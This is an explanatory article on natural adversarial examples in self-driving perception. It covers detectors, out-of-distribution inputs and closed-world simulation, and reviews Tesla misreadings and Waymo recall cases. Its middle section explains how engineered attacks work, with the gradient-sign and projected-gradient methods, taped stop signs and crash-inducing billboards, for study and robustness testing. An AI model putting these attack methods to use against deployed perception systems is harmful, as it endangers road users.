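# Naturally occurring adversarial examples in self-driving perception, and why closed-world simulation misses them

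## What do self-driving cars perceive, and what is a closed-world test?

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle without a human driver. Perception is the part that turns camera, lidar and radar data into a list of objects, surfaces and signals around the car. It sometimes misreads real scenes that nobody arranged to fool it. The same happens in driver-assistance systems, which still need a human to watch the road. In June 2021, a Tesla on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, displayed an endless trail of traffic lights on a highway because the truck ahead was carrying deactivated ones, according to Futurism's *Who put all these traffic lights in the middle of the road?*. Researchers call such a case a natural adversarial example, meaning an unaltered real object, scene or condition that a model gets wrong although people usually read it correctly.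 What each part of the software passes to the next determines where such an error starts and whether a later part can still catch it.

### From sensors to a driving plan

*Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, divides automated driving into sensing, perception, planning and control. Engineers usually count detection and tracking as parts of perception, and put a prediction stage between perception and planning.

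Cameras record colour and fine detail, including the text on a sign and the colour of a signal. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed, and it keeps working in rain and fog. Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan* distinguishes active sensors such as lidar and radar, which emit their own signal, from cameras, which depend on ambient light. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that the robotaxi company combines all three sensors with a detailed map. Tesla's robotaxis use cameras alone. The sensors produce raw data that does not yet identify any objects.

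A detector, normally a neural network, finds the objects. For each object in an image, it outputs a class label, such as "pedestrian", and five numbers. *UTrack* (2024) lists these numbers as two for the centre of a box around the object, two for the box's width and height, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Detectors for driving often also estimate distance, orientation and velocity. A tracker then matches the boxes in one frame to the boxes in the next, which links detections of the same object over time.

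Prediction uses those histories to forecast where each road user will be over the next several seconds. Waymo says its system predicts many possible paths for other road users, with different expectations for cars, cyclists and pedestrians. A wrong label can therefore spoil the forecast even when the box is in the right place. The planner receives the forecasts, the car's own position and the map. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) divides planning into three levels: choosing a route to the destination, then a behaviour such as yielding or changing lane, then the exact motion. Control turns that motion into steering, throttle and braking.

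Modular driving systems lose information as it passes from one module to the next. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) points out that these systems commonly represent every moving object as a three-dimensional box, and that later modules cannot recover whatever the box leaves out. The detector's uncertainty is often lost at the same step. The interfaces between modules may carry little more than position, velocity, acceleration and distance, and *Li-ViP3D++* (2026) finds no practical method yet that stops errors from building up across stages while the system still runs in real time. For example, a planner that receives only "traffic light, 30 metres ahead" cannot tell that the light is being carried as cargo.

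Some cars now use end-to-end learning instead. Engineers train one network to turn sensor data into steering and acceleration, or into a planned path, adjusting every layer to reduce the error in the output. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, describe version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, released in 2024, as the first in which a single network replaced the company's whole chain. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) divides end-to-end models into those that output only actions and those that also produce intermediate perception outputs. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes Waymo's intermediate approach, in which an encoder produces a list of objects and also embeddings, which are strings of numbers representing learned features that nobody has named. A decoder uses both to predict and plan. Waymo trains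 the encoder and decoder together, and a separate layer checks each trajectory before the car follows it.

Merging the stages widens the narrow interface between them, so the network can in principle carry forward detail that a box would drop. It also makes a failure harder to locate, since there may be no box to inspect, and Waymo objects to pure end-to-end designs for much the same reason. Merged models still depend on their training data. Nebot and Berrio Perez expect them to generalise better than older designs, but write that a model trained to imitate human drivers can struggle where examples are sparse or absent. Their remedy is a second round of training on rare situations, some collected from the fleet and some simulated.

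### What a detector learns, and what its score means

A detector learns from labelled examples. People, often with the help of software, draw boxes around the objects in a large set of images or lidar scans and name each one. Training then adjusts the network until its boxes and names match theirs. *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) notes that most deployed detectors cover only a fixed list of categories that their developers chose in advance, such as vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists.

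Everything outside the boxes counts as background, and the detector learns to ignore it. This is a problem for objects that aren't on the list of categories, such as debris, an animal or an unfamiliar type of vehicle. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) describes two possible errors. The detector may give the unknown object one of its known labels with high confidence, or it may output nothing. Lidar can help in the second case, because a laser pulse bounces off a mattress whether or not "mattress" is a category, but another part of the software has to use the resulting points.

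In a calibrated detector, the confidence score works as a probability, so that out of 100 detections with a score of 70%, 70 are correct. Neural detectors are generally not that well calibrated, on familiar or unfamiliar data, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025). Low scores also usually don't reach the planner as warnings. Engineers set a threshold, and the software discards every box that scores below it, as *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) explains. If the threshold is 0.5 and a pedestrian in fog scores 0.4, a planner that works only from the remaining boxes gets no sign that a pedestrian might be there. Nor does it get a score for how likely that patch of road is to be empty. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) warns that detectors are often overconfident that areas with no detected objects are safe.

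Engineers usually pick the threshold on data that resembles the training data. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews two experiments in which conditions then change. Oksuz and colleagues tuned a detector on one collection of driving images and tested it on another, where most of its errors were missed objects. Kuzucu and colleagues recalibrated a detector's scores for images with added fog. The scores improved, but the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. Neither method guarantees a particular miss rate when conditions differ from those in the tuning data.

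### Out-of-distribution inputs and rare cases

An input is out-of-distribution when it is unlike the model's training data. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, draws the training data as dots on a chart, which might represent something like how slippery the road is. The dots form two clusters, one from dry days and one from wet days. The model should handle a new situation well if it falls inside a cluster.

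Point A lies between the clusters and might be a damp road after rain. Without examples of this, the model could arbitrarily treat the road as entirely dry or entirely wet. Point B lies far outside both clusters and might be a flood or a frozen road, for which the model has no basis to extrapolate. The flood is probably easier for a safety check to flag because it is far from any familiar data, whereas the damp road has familiar data on either side. Koopman's chart has only two dimensions, but real driving data have many more, which leaves a great deal of space between clusters.

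Some situations that occur in ordinary driving are missing from the data. For example, oil or sand can make a dry road slippery, but this happens so rarely that even a large data set may contain no examples of it. Engineers say that driving has a heavy tail because there are very many kinds of rare events like this.

Koopman defines an edge case as anything that the training data under-represent or leave out, regardless of how often it occurs in the world. Heavy parkas are common, but a data set collected in summer will have few of them. Koopman's own team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones, where yellow raincoats and high-visibility vests are common. Engineers use "rare case" and "corner case" in much the same way, for situations that are scarce or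 absent in the training and test data, even if they seem common to people.

Koopman stretches the definition a little too far when he writes that, barring an equipment defect, any mistake by the vehicle means it has met an edge case. The term then can't explain a mistake, because the mistake is the only proof that the term applies. A network can also get situations wrong that its training data covered well. It is more useful to make the narrower point that nobody can tell from a video whether a scene was a rare case for the car without knowing what the training data contained.

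### Misread objects and misread scenes

*Anticipatory Thinking Challenges in Open Worlds* (Amos-Binks, Dannenhauer and Gilpin, 2023) separates two levels at which perception can fail. In an object-level failure, the system mislabels an object or misses it, as with the people in yellow clothing, or when a car mistakes the moon for a yellow light. In a scene-level failure, the system labels the objects correctly but misses what they mean together. The paper classes the truck with the traffic lights as a scene-level failure, since the lights really were traffic lights.

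An example from Koopman shows why correct labels may not be enough. A person stands with a hand on a stop sign's pole. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross if they mean to, and then go. If the person is a construction worker holding up the sign, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". In both scenes, the car detects a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign. The right behaviour depends on whether the pole is fixed in the ground, which a list of boxes and labels may not record.

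The line between the levels depends on the detector's list of categories. If a developer added "traffic light as cargo" to the list and the detector still output an ordinary traffic light, the same error would count as object-level. The distinction is still useful, because more pictures of traffic lights would do little to help a system that already recognises them.

After perceiving a scene, a self-driving system must decide how to act on it. It may identify a flooded lane correctly and still plan a path through it. The Tesla behind the truck, by contrast, misread the scene but never braked as if for a red light, so the error did not lead to a dangerous manoeuvre.

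### Closed worlds and open roads

Developers limit what a system has to cope with by restricting where and when it drives. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it was specifically designed to operate in, including weather, geography, time of day and features of the road or traffic. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes this standard definition from the engineering body SAE. A draft of the first global UN regulation on automated driving required manufacturers to describe these conditions, including road types, speed limits, lighting and other road users, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

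Such a description limits the driving conditions far more than it limits what a car may encounter in them. For example, a domain of dry city streets in daylight at up to 40 miles per hour excludes snow and motorways, but a car could still meet a truck carrying a load of traffic lights.

In a closed world, someone can list everything that may occur. Amos-Binks and colleagues give the games Go and StarCraft as examples. They compare current AI systems to a home insurer, who works from a short, stable list of perils, such as fire and flood, and has ample records of each. A public road is an open world, where things that nobody listed can appear.

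A closed-world simulation is a simulated test whose objects, situations and ranges of conditions were all listed in advance. It can still be very large. Twenty vehicle models, ten kinds of weather and fifty road layouts make 10,000 combinations, and varying speeds and distances multiplies them further. But no run will include a truck carrying traffic lights unless someone put one on the list. This is why Amos-Binks and colleagues complain that autonomous vehicles are "deployed in an open-world but tested in closed-world simulations".

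This complaint applies to the simulated part of testing, not all of it, and matters most for situations that no one has yet met on the road. NHTSA describes a cycle in which developers move back and forth between simulation, test tracks and public roads, and recreate in simulation or on the track what they met in traffic. The UN regulation adopted in June 2026 requires evidence from simulation, track tests and real-world trials, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

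In "closed-loop" simulation, a term that Waymo and others use, the simulated traffic reacts when the car brakes or swerves. In open-loop simulation, the car moves through a recording that doesn't respond to it. A closed-loop simulator can still be a closed world if its vehicles react realistically but all come from a fixed set. Waymo credits closed-loop simulation with exposing some of the rarest events before its cars meet them in traffic. Even after more than 20 billion simulated miles, though, the company maintains that driving with nobody at the wheel reveals new situations that simulations "might unconsciously smooth over".

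## How do natural adversarial examples differ from engineered ones?

An engineered adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model err. Researchers studied these for years before turning to natural ones, and the word "adversarial" comes from that earlier work. Natural examples arise without anyone designing them, and this difference affects how often they occur, what protects against them and how to interpret a test score.

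### How an attacker computes a change

Suppose a classifier correctly gives a photo x the label y. Its loss, L(x, y), grows as the classifier assigns less probability to y. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights. An attacker leaves the weights unchanged and alters the photo. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes the attack as a search for the change d that makes L(x + d, y) as large as possible while d stays within a bound, ε. The bound often applies to every colour value of every pixel. If ε is 2/255, a red value of 120 on the usual scale of 0 to 255 can move only between 118 and 122, which a person wouldn't notice.

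The fast gradient sign method finds a change in one step. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, derive it by treating the loss as a straight line close to x. The gradient, ∇ₓL, lists how steeply the loss rises as each colour value increases. On a straight line, the attacker does best by raising every value with a positive slope by the full ε and lowering every value with a negative slope by the full ε:

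x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 or −1. The loss then rises by roughly ε times the sum of the slopes' absolute values. A photo of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so small effects add up. If colour values run from 0 to 1, the slopes average 0.001 in absolute value and ε is 2/255, the loss rises by about 1.2. With the usual logarithmic loss, that cuts the probability of the correct label to less than a third of what it was. Random noise of the same size would do much less, because its effects would mostly cancel out.

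Projected gradient descent, which Yan and Yin describe as the standard method in practice, repeats the gradient calculation in small steps and moves the photo back inside the bound whenever a step takes it outside. The attacker can aim for a particular wrong label or accept any wrong label. Computing the gradient requires access to the network, but an attacker without access can query the model and use its outputs, or build the example on another network and hope that it also fools the target.

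*Text as Partial Constraint* (2026) tested CLIP, a model that matches images to text, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. CLIP labelled 74.9% of the unaltered photos correctly, but it got none right under a strong adversarial attack with ε at 2/255.

### Altered signs and billboards

An attacker can rarely edit the pixels inside a car's computer, so researchers began altering objects its cameras would see. These alterations have to work at different distances, angles and light levels, so they are usually large enough for people to see. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues showed that a few pieces of tape could make a recognition model classify a stop sign as a 45 mph sign. Two years later, DeepBillboard generated images for roadside billboards that would cause steering errors in a network that drives a car.

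In *NaturalADV*, Von Stein tested how closely an adversarial billboard can resemble an ordinary one and still work. Her program started with a computed picture that made a simulated car crash in 53% of runs, then adjusted it to balance looking like a harmless picture against keeping its effect on the steering network. When the program gave 10% of the weight to looking harmless, the crash rate fell to 22%. At equal weights it was 2%, and at 75% it was zero. The study was small and covered only one kind of attack, but in it the billboard lost nearly all its effect well before it matched the harmless picture.

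### ImageNet-A: real photographs that a classifier got wrong

With a natural adversarial example, nobody optimises anything or intends any harm, and the world sets how often the case occurs. *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (2024) gives a formal definition:

A = {x ∈ S | O(x) ≠ F(x)}

Here S is the set of images that occur naturally and look realistic to people, O(x) is the true label and F(x) is the model's label. The formula has no ε because a natural example isn't a changed version of another image. It also depends on F, so a photo can be a natural adversarial example for one model but not for another. The formula covers every error on a real image, including photos too blurry for anyone to identify, so people also check the images in test sets.

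Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built the best-known test set, ImageNet-A. They chose 200 ImageNet categories that a model should not confuse and downloaded photos of them from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr. They ran two versions of ResNet-50, a common classifier, on ten crops of each photo, and discarded the photo if either version labelled any crop correctly or gave the correct label more than 15% confidence. To keep the errors varied, they allowed each particular confusion, such as a Persian cat taken for a lynx, at most 15 times. Finally, they picked clear photos by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photos, 8,925 remained after the classifiers' filter, 1,452 after the limit on repeated confusions, and 80 after the hand selection. The whole set has 7,500 photos.

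Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people label about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly. Ordinary classifiers also scored 90% or more on normal ImageNet photos from the same 200 categories, but DenseNet-121, which wasn't used to filter the photos, scored about 2% on ImageNet-A. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch scored 2.17%. Roughly ten times as much labelled training data raised that to 11.41%, and the best newer design they tested reached 28.2%. Training on 80% of ImageNet-A didn't clearly help with the remaining 20%, so the photos didn't share a few simple traits that a network could learn from several thousand examples.

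Large models have since matched human accuracy on ImageNet-A. *Perception Encoder* (2025) reports 92.6% for its largest model and 90.5% for SigLIP 2, a competing model. Both match a photo to category names without training on ImageNet's labels. *DINOv3* (2025) instead trained a simple classifier on top of several frozen models, and the best three scored between 84.6% and 89.0%. These models learned from huge image collections that may have included some of ImageNet-A's photos or close copies.

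Small models still score poorly. In the *Perception Encoder* comparison, those with about 0.1 billion parameters in the image network scored between 45% and 62%. Larger models are more accurate but slower. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a larger version of Perception Encoder scored 88.1% and processed about 100 images a second on a consumer graphics card, while the small version scored 62.0% and processed more than 900. This trade-off matters in a car, which has to process several camera streams at once with limited computing power.

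### Natural Adversarial Objects: the same idea for detectors

A classifier gives one label to a whole photo, whereas a car's detector also has to find each object. Lau, Kim and colleagues at Scale AI, a data-labeling company, built a test set for detectors in *Natural Adversarial Objects* (2021). They ran a detector called EfficientDet-D7 on about 1.9 million photos from OpenImages, a public collection with 600 object categories. The detector had been trained on COCO, a standard data set with only 80 categories.

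"Natural Adversarial Objects" examines two kinds of detector error, both made with confidence above 0.8. In the first, the detector drew a box that matched no labelled object. In the second, the box was in the right place but had the wrong label. At least one such error occurred in 43,860 photos. Five people then checked each case and rejected it if the original label was wrong or the object was blurry, partly hidden or only a picture of the thing. This left 7,934 photos, in which annotators marked 9,943 objects from COCO's categories.

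Lau and colleagues chose not to select images for the set based on objects the detector missed, because they found such misses too common in crowded scenes. This limits the set's use for driving, where failing to detect a pedestrian can be worse than mislabeling one.

The detectors' scores below are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed objects and false boxes. The last column ignores false boxes on objects outside COCO's 80 categories, such as sharks.

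| Detector | COCO | Natural Adversarial Objects | Natural Adversarial Objects, ignoring unlisted objects |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Faster R-CNN | 21.2 | 13.5 | 22.8 |
| Mask R-CNN | 37.9 | 15.2 | 24.6 |
| RetinaNet | 39.2 | 11.1 | 19.5 |
| EfficientDet-D2 | 43.5 | 12.8 | 25.4 |
| EfficientDet-D4 | 49.3 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| EfficientDet-D7 | 53.4 | 13.6 | 26.6 |

EfficientDet-D7 lost 74.5% of its COCO score. About a third of that loss disappears when the scoring ignores objects the detector had no correct label for.

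Lau and colleagues offer three explanations for the errors, one of which is gaps in COCO's coverage. The dataset has no fish category, for example, so it contains few underwater photos. When they mapped photos by visual similarity, the new test photos clustered where COCO had few examples. In these regions, the detector mistook fish for birds and insects for umbrellas.

Another explanation is that detectors make too little use of an object's surroundings. When the team cut out objects and pasted them onto six new backgrounds, including a forest, a road and an underwater scene, the detector's confidence barely changed. *How to Identify a Model's Vulnerabilities to Natural Adversarial Objects* (Kim, 2022) gives the example of a shark labelled as an airplane, though the surrounding water should have made that label less likely. Hendrycks and colleagues found the opposite problem in classifiers,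 which sometimes identified an object from its usual background, such as a shovel from snow.

The third explanation is that detectors depend heavily on texture and small parts. When the team swapped patches inside an object's bounding box until its shape was barely recognisable, confidence fell only modestly, and the detector still labelled the shark an airplane.

The blind spots are the most useful of these explanations, because they separate the hard photos from the ordinary ones. The background and patch tests gave similar results on ordinary COCO photos, which the detector handled far better. Ignoring the background and relying on texture may make a detector vulnerable in general, but they don't explain why it fails on some photos and not others.

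### What it means to let a model choose its own test

A set of photos chosen because one model got them wrong exaggerates that model's weakness. ResNet-50's score of about 2% on ImageNet-A doesn't mean it gets 98% of real photos wrong. Only about 11% of the dragonfly photos remained after filtering, and some of those probably had wrong labels or no clear view of the insect. The 7,934 photos in Scale AI's set are about 0.4% of those the team searched.

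The effect also distorts comparisons between models. EfficientDet-D7 beats the smaller D4 by four points on COCO but scores below it on Natural Adversarial Objects, whose photos were selected using D7's mistakes, some of which D4 avoids. Lau and colleagues conclude that newer detectors are no more robust than older ones. The selection weakens that conclusion because it most lowers the score of D7, the strongest detector on COCO, and probably lowers the scores of its close relatives too. When the scoring ignores unlisted objects, the three EfficientDet models score highest.

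Still, the photos are hard for more than one model. Every detector except Faster R-CNN lost more than half its score on the full set, and ImageNet-A was very hard for classifiers with quite different designs. But such a set becomes outdated, because today's best models make their own mistakes, and a collection filtered with ResNet-50 will include few of them. A high score on ImageNet-A shows that a model has overcome weaknesses that were common in 2019, but finding its current weaknesses requires a new search with that model.

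### Does training against attacks help with natural failures?

The usual defence against engineered examples is adversarial training. For each training photo, a program finds a damaging change within the bound, and training then adjusts the network's weights, θ, to lower the loss on the changed photo. Averaged over the training data, the goal is:

min over θ of E[max over d within ε of L(x + d, y)]

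If natural mistakes had the same cause as engineered ones, adversarial training should reduce both. In 2019, Hendrycks and colleagues found no benefit on natural ones. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 had 1.68% accuracy on ImageNet-A, against 2.17% for the ordinary one, though both scores are too close to zero for the difference to mean much.

*Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a better measurement by comparing an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photos that no model had filtered. The adversarially trained network correctly classified 2,140 photos that the ordinary network got wrong (4.28% of all photos), but misclassified 5,002 that the ordinary network got right (10%). Training against larger changes produced fewer corrections (1,807) and more new mistakes (8,463). Some of the corrections may have little to do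 with adversarial training, because two separately trained networks seldom make exactly the same errors.

Natural and engineered adversarial examples share some causes, though. When Zhang and colleagues removed the finest detail from photos that only the adversarially trained network had labelled correctly, the ordinary network got 31.8% of them right. This suggests that fine patterns, which engineered attacks also exploit, had been misleading it. The effect was very specific to each photo. When the team transferred the fine detail to other photos, the network gave them the same wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. Cropping 2% from the edges fixed about a third of the mistakes in this group, but caused about as many new ones in other photos.

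Training against attacks can also reduce accuracy on unaltered images in newer models that match images to text. *Text as Partial Constraint* reports that CLIP averaged 73.1% on unaltered images across 14 data sets, while a version trained against attacks with a method called TeCoA averaged 61.6%. The paper's own method averaged 76.2% and resisted attacks better than TeCoA, so protection against attacks doesn't have to reduce ordinary accuracy.

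*Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested eight methods of training the small SigLIP model against attacks. The trained models scored 75% to 82% on artistic renditions of ImageNet objects and 54% to 60% on sketches. *Perception Encoder* lists scores of 90.2% and 67.9% for SigLIP without this training. The two papers may have run their tests differently, so the gap is only a rough indication of the training's effect. Drawings also pose a different challenge from strange but real scenes.

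Robustness to natural changes doesn't seem to carry over to attacks either. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP models coped better than standard ImageNet models with natural changes in the data, but generally not with synthetic changes or engineered attacks. None of these experiments used a driving system. Based on these results, a developer shouldn't treat resistance to attacks as evidence that a car will handle rare scenes, and should test for each separately.

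### Comparison and borderline cases

Engineered attacks are easier to reason about because the size of the change is bounded. Yan and Yin describe a defence called randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common label. It can guarantee, with high probability, that no change below a calculated size will alter that label. No equivalent guarantee exists for a truck carrying traffic lights, because there is no original scene from which to measure the change.

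| | Engineered | Natural |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Someone searches for an input that raises the model's loss | An ordinary object, scene or condition happens to mislead the model |
| Size of change | Within a set bound for pixel attacks; larger for physical ones | None to measure, since nobody altered an original |
| Visibility to people | Pixel changes are often invisible; tape and billboards are visible | Fully visible, and people usually read the scene correctly |
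| Frequency | Depends on attackers' motives and access | Depends on how often the case occurs where the car drives |
| Defence | Adversarial training; guarantees within a bound | Broader training data and stronger models; no general guarantee |
| What a test result means | How well the model withstands a given attack within a given bound | How well the model handles a chosen set of hard cases, not how often it fails on the road |

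Some cases are harder to classify. A stop sign that has faded in the sun and that a car misreads is a natural example, because nobody altered it. Graffiti is less clear because a person did alter the sign, but it still counts as natural if that person wasn't trying to fool a model. "Unaltered" in the definition should therefore mean that nobody changed the object to fool a model. Stickers that someone tested on a detector before placing them are an attack, even if they look like graffiti.

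Researchers don't use the term "naturally occurring adversarial example" consistently. In *Anticipatory Thinking Assessment* (2022), Amos-Binks and Gilpin use it for a taped stop sign that a model classified as a speed limit sign, but researchers had placed the tape to cause that error. Amos-Binks and Gilpin may mean that the sign was a physical object rather than an edited image file, which is a different distinction.

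Their own experiment also mixes the two kinds. To imitate signs that are faded or covered in stickers or graffiti, they changed the colours in ten photos, nearly all of which ResNet-50 had labelled "street sign". But they used the model's gradient to guide the changes, as an attacker would. Most of the labels changed within three or four steps, often to "spotlight" or "digital clock". Seven of the ten photos ended up with the wrong label whichever colour channel the program changed. This shows that ResNet-50 is sensitive to colour, but not that it would misread a faded sign, since weather doesn't follow the gradient. A fairer test would apply the range of fading found on real signs and count the errors.

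A search can also engineer only the arrangement of natural objects. The testing tool TrashFuzz, for example, chooses where to place ordinary roadside objects without altering them. ImageNet-A also came from a search for a model's mistakes, but its photos show scenes that had already occurred. An arrangement found in simulation may be common on real streets or may never occur there, so someone has to check before using it to estimate risk.

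## Which rare scenes have caught self-driving cars on real roads?

Evidence about rare scenes in real traffic comes mainly from videos drivers have posted of driver-assistance systems misreading things, and from Waymo's descriptions of its robotaxis' mistakes in public statements and in recall reports to NHTSA. The recall reports are better evidence, because Waymo has its cars' sensor data and can check what the software detected. But Waymo writes the reports itself, keeps them short and often gives no cause, so readers have to infer what went wrong from the description of the defect, the chronology and the fix.

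An error can start at any of five stages: detection (finding an object), classification (giving it the right name and properties), prediction, understanding of the scene, and choice of action.

Most robotaxi recalls are handled without sending cars to a garage. Waymo owns its whole fleet and fixes a defect by installing new software or changing where and when the cars may drive. The number of vehicles in a recall includes every one running the affected software, not only those that made the mistake. That number rose from 444 in early 2024 to 4,488 in November 2026, largely because the fleet grew.

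### Misreadings that drivers filmed

The truck carrying traffic lights and the moon mistaken for a yellow light both involved Teslas, and the evidence for both comes from online posts. Amos-Binks and Gilpin credit their pictures to a TikTok user and a Reddit user. Jordan Nelson, a Tesla driver who posted a widely shared video of the moon error in July 2021, wrote that the car wanted to keep slowing down. In another case, a car mistook red text on a flag for a stoplight.

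In the moon and flag cases, the software misclassified a real object, one yellow and round, the other red and bright. A person can tell the moon from a traffic light within seconds, because a traffic light gets closer as the car moves and the moon doesn't. The truck's lights were real, so that error was a failure to understand the scene rather than a misclassification.

A video of a dashboard is weak evidence about the software behind it. The screen shows a simplified picture for the driver, and the planner may use other information or not use what is displayed. The Tesla behind the truck, for instance, never braked. Nelson's car apparently did slow down in response to the moon, but the driver's account is the only evidence that the misreading was the cause.

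Videos also give no failure rate, because few people film the nights when their car ignores the moon. Amos-Binks and Gilpin write that natural adversarial examples are difficult to find and document, which helps explain why researchers return to the same few clips. The clips show that such errors happen, but not how many of them change the way the car drives.

### A towed pickup, a pole and a series of gates

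On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup that faced backwards and sat at an angle across a centre turn lane and a traffic lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup. The tow truck didn't stop, and a few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt.

In February 2024, Waymo said publicly that its software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move because the pickup and the tow truck persistently pointed in different directions. The company recalled the software on 444 vehicles, which it had finished updating in January.

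According to Waymo, the failure was in prediction. A vehicle nearly always travels along the line it points in, so its orientation is normally a good guide to where it will go next, but this pickup's orientation was misleading. Arguably, though, the system lacked knowledge about the scene. A person who sees the tow truck pulling the pickup expects the two to move together, whereas a system that forecasts each vehicle separately has to predict the pickup's path despite its orientation.

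The second collision matters as much as the first because robotaxis in a fleet run the same software, so a scene the software can't handle can cause every car that drives past to fail. Human drivers differ in experience and attention, so one may cope with an odd sight where another doesn't.

The next recall followed a crash in May 2024, when an empty Waymo car pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole. *Ads software error may cause crash*, a copy of NHTSA's summary, lists 672 vehicles with software that could fail to avoid "a pole or similar object". Waymo had updated all of them by 6 June.

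Waymo's filing gave three conditions for such a collision. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, with no hard edge, such as a kerb, mapped between it and the drivable surface. The perception system had given the pole a low damage score, an estimate of how much harm hitting it would do. And the pole lay on the car's intended path. The system had detected the pole but badly underestimated the harm of hitting it, which is a classification error in the broad sense. A mapped hard edge might have kept the car away from the pole despite this error. Most poles stand behind a kerb, so a car can avoid them for years without having to estimate how solid they are.

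Waymo's cars hit barriers across the road over a longer period. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 and cited seven collisions between December 2022 and April 2024. Waymo then reported nine more, the last in December 2024. None of the 16 collisions caused an injury.

Waymo attributes these collisions to how its software either detected the barrier or reacted to it. The software may have missed a thin chain, mistaken a closed gate for something harmless, or recognised the barrier but braked too late. The company marked the cause as "not reported", so the collisions can't be sorted by cause. The 16 collisions involved barriers of different shapes and may well have had several causes.

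This case also shows that the date of a recall is a poor guide to when a problem existed. Waymo released the main software fix on 7 November 2024 and had it on every car by 26 December, but its safety board did not decide on a recall until 1 May 2025, to meet reporting obligations. Waymo says the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of these collisions, but does not claim that it ended them.

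### A flooded road that the car detected

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo writes that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". Waymo describes the defect as a car on a faster road possibly slowing down instead of stopping when it suspects that a lane is impassable. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

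This is the clearest case in which the car detected the hazard, and the failure seems to have been in its choice of action. More flood photos might make the detector more certain about water, but they wouldn't by themselves change a rule that makes the car drive slowly into a road that may be impassable.

The word "potentially" complicates this a little, because sensors that register the surface of the water may reveal little about its depth. The car may have had good evidence that the road was flooded but not of how dangerous the flood was. Better perception of depth would have helped, but the planner had to act on the evidence it had, and one possible mistake was much worse than the other. Stopping for a shallow puddle holds up traffic, while entering deep water can cause the vehicle to lose control, which is the risk Waymo names in the report. Slowing down was therefore a bad compromise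 here, though it is a reasonable one for many uncertain objects.

On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars off faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This first remedy didn't improve the cars' ability to recognise or handle floods, and Waymo was still developing a final one when it filed the report on 6 May. The restriction was quick to apply and probably effective against forecast storms. But it depends on somebody anticipating where water will collect, so it wouldn't protect against a burst water main on a dry day.

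### Closed freeways in spring and autumn 2026

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into a planned construction zone. Five more Waymo cars made the same kind of mistake in the city on 19 April. Waymo's internal safety committee restricted freeway driving until the company had made changes to help the cars recognize and respond to closures.

On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes with active construction by driving between the cones that separated the closed lane from the one beside it. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* (Transport Topics) reports that none of the 13 entries resulted in a collision or injury. One couple, though, said their car sped through a construction zone in May with police behind it (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty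 Controlling Its Vehicles*).

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, Waymo describes the two groups of entries differently. In Phoenix, the cars "did not recognize" the ramp closure signs. That is a failure of detection or classification, and it is closer to a pure perception failure than any other Waymo case here. In the Bay Area, Waymo attributes the entries to the software putting too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone".

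The "and/or" covers two different faults. If a car recognised the construction zone but entered it to get away from something else, it chose the wrong action. If it didn't recognise the zone, it most likely failed to understand the scene. The cars passed between the cones without a reported collision, which suggests that they detected the cones as objects to avoid. A gap between two cones can be wide enough for a car, but people treat the row as a barrier because they know why someone put it there.

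Waymo changed its software to recognise freeway construction zones better, give them priority over other hazards, and slow down when the car might be inside one. It also improved the response to emergency vehicles in these zones, tracked planned closures more closely, and made more use of remote assistance from people who advise the cars. It began updating cars on 16 June, returned to freeways on 25 June, and had the new software on every driverless car by 29 June.

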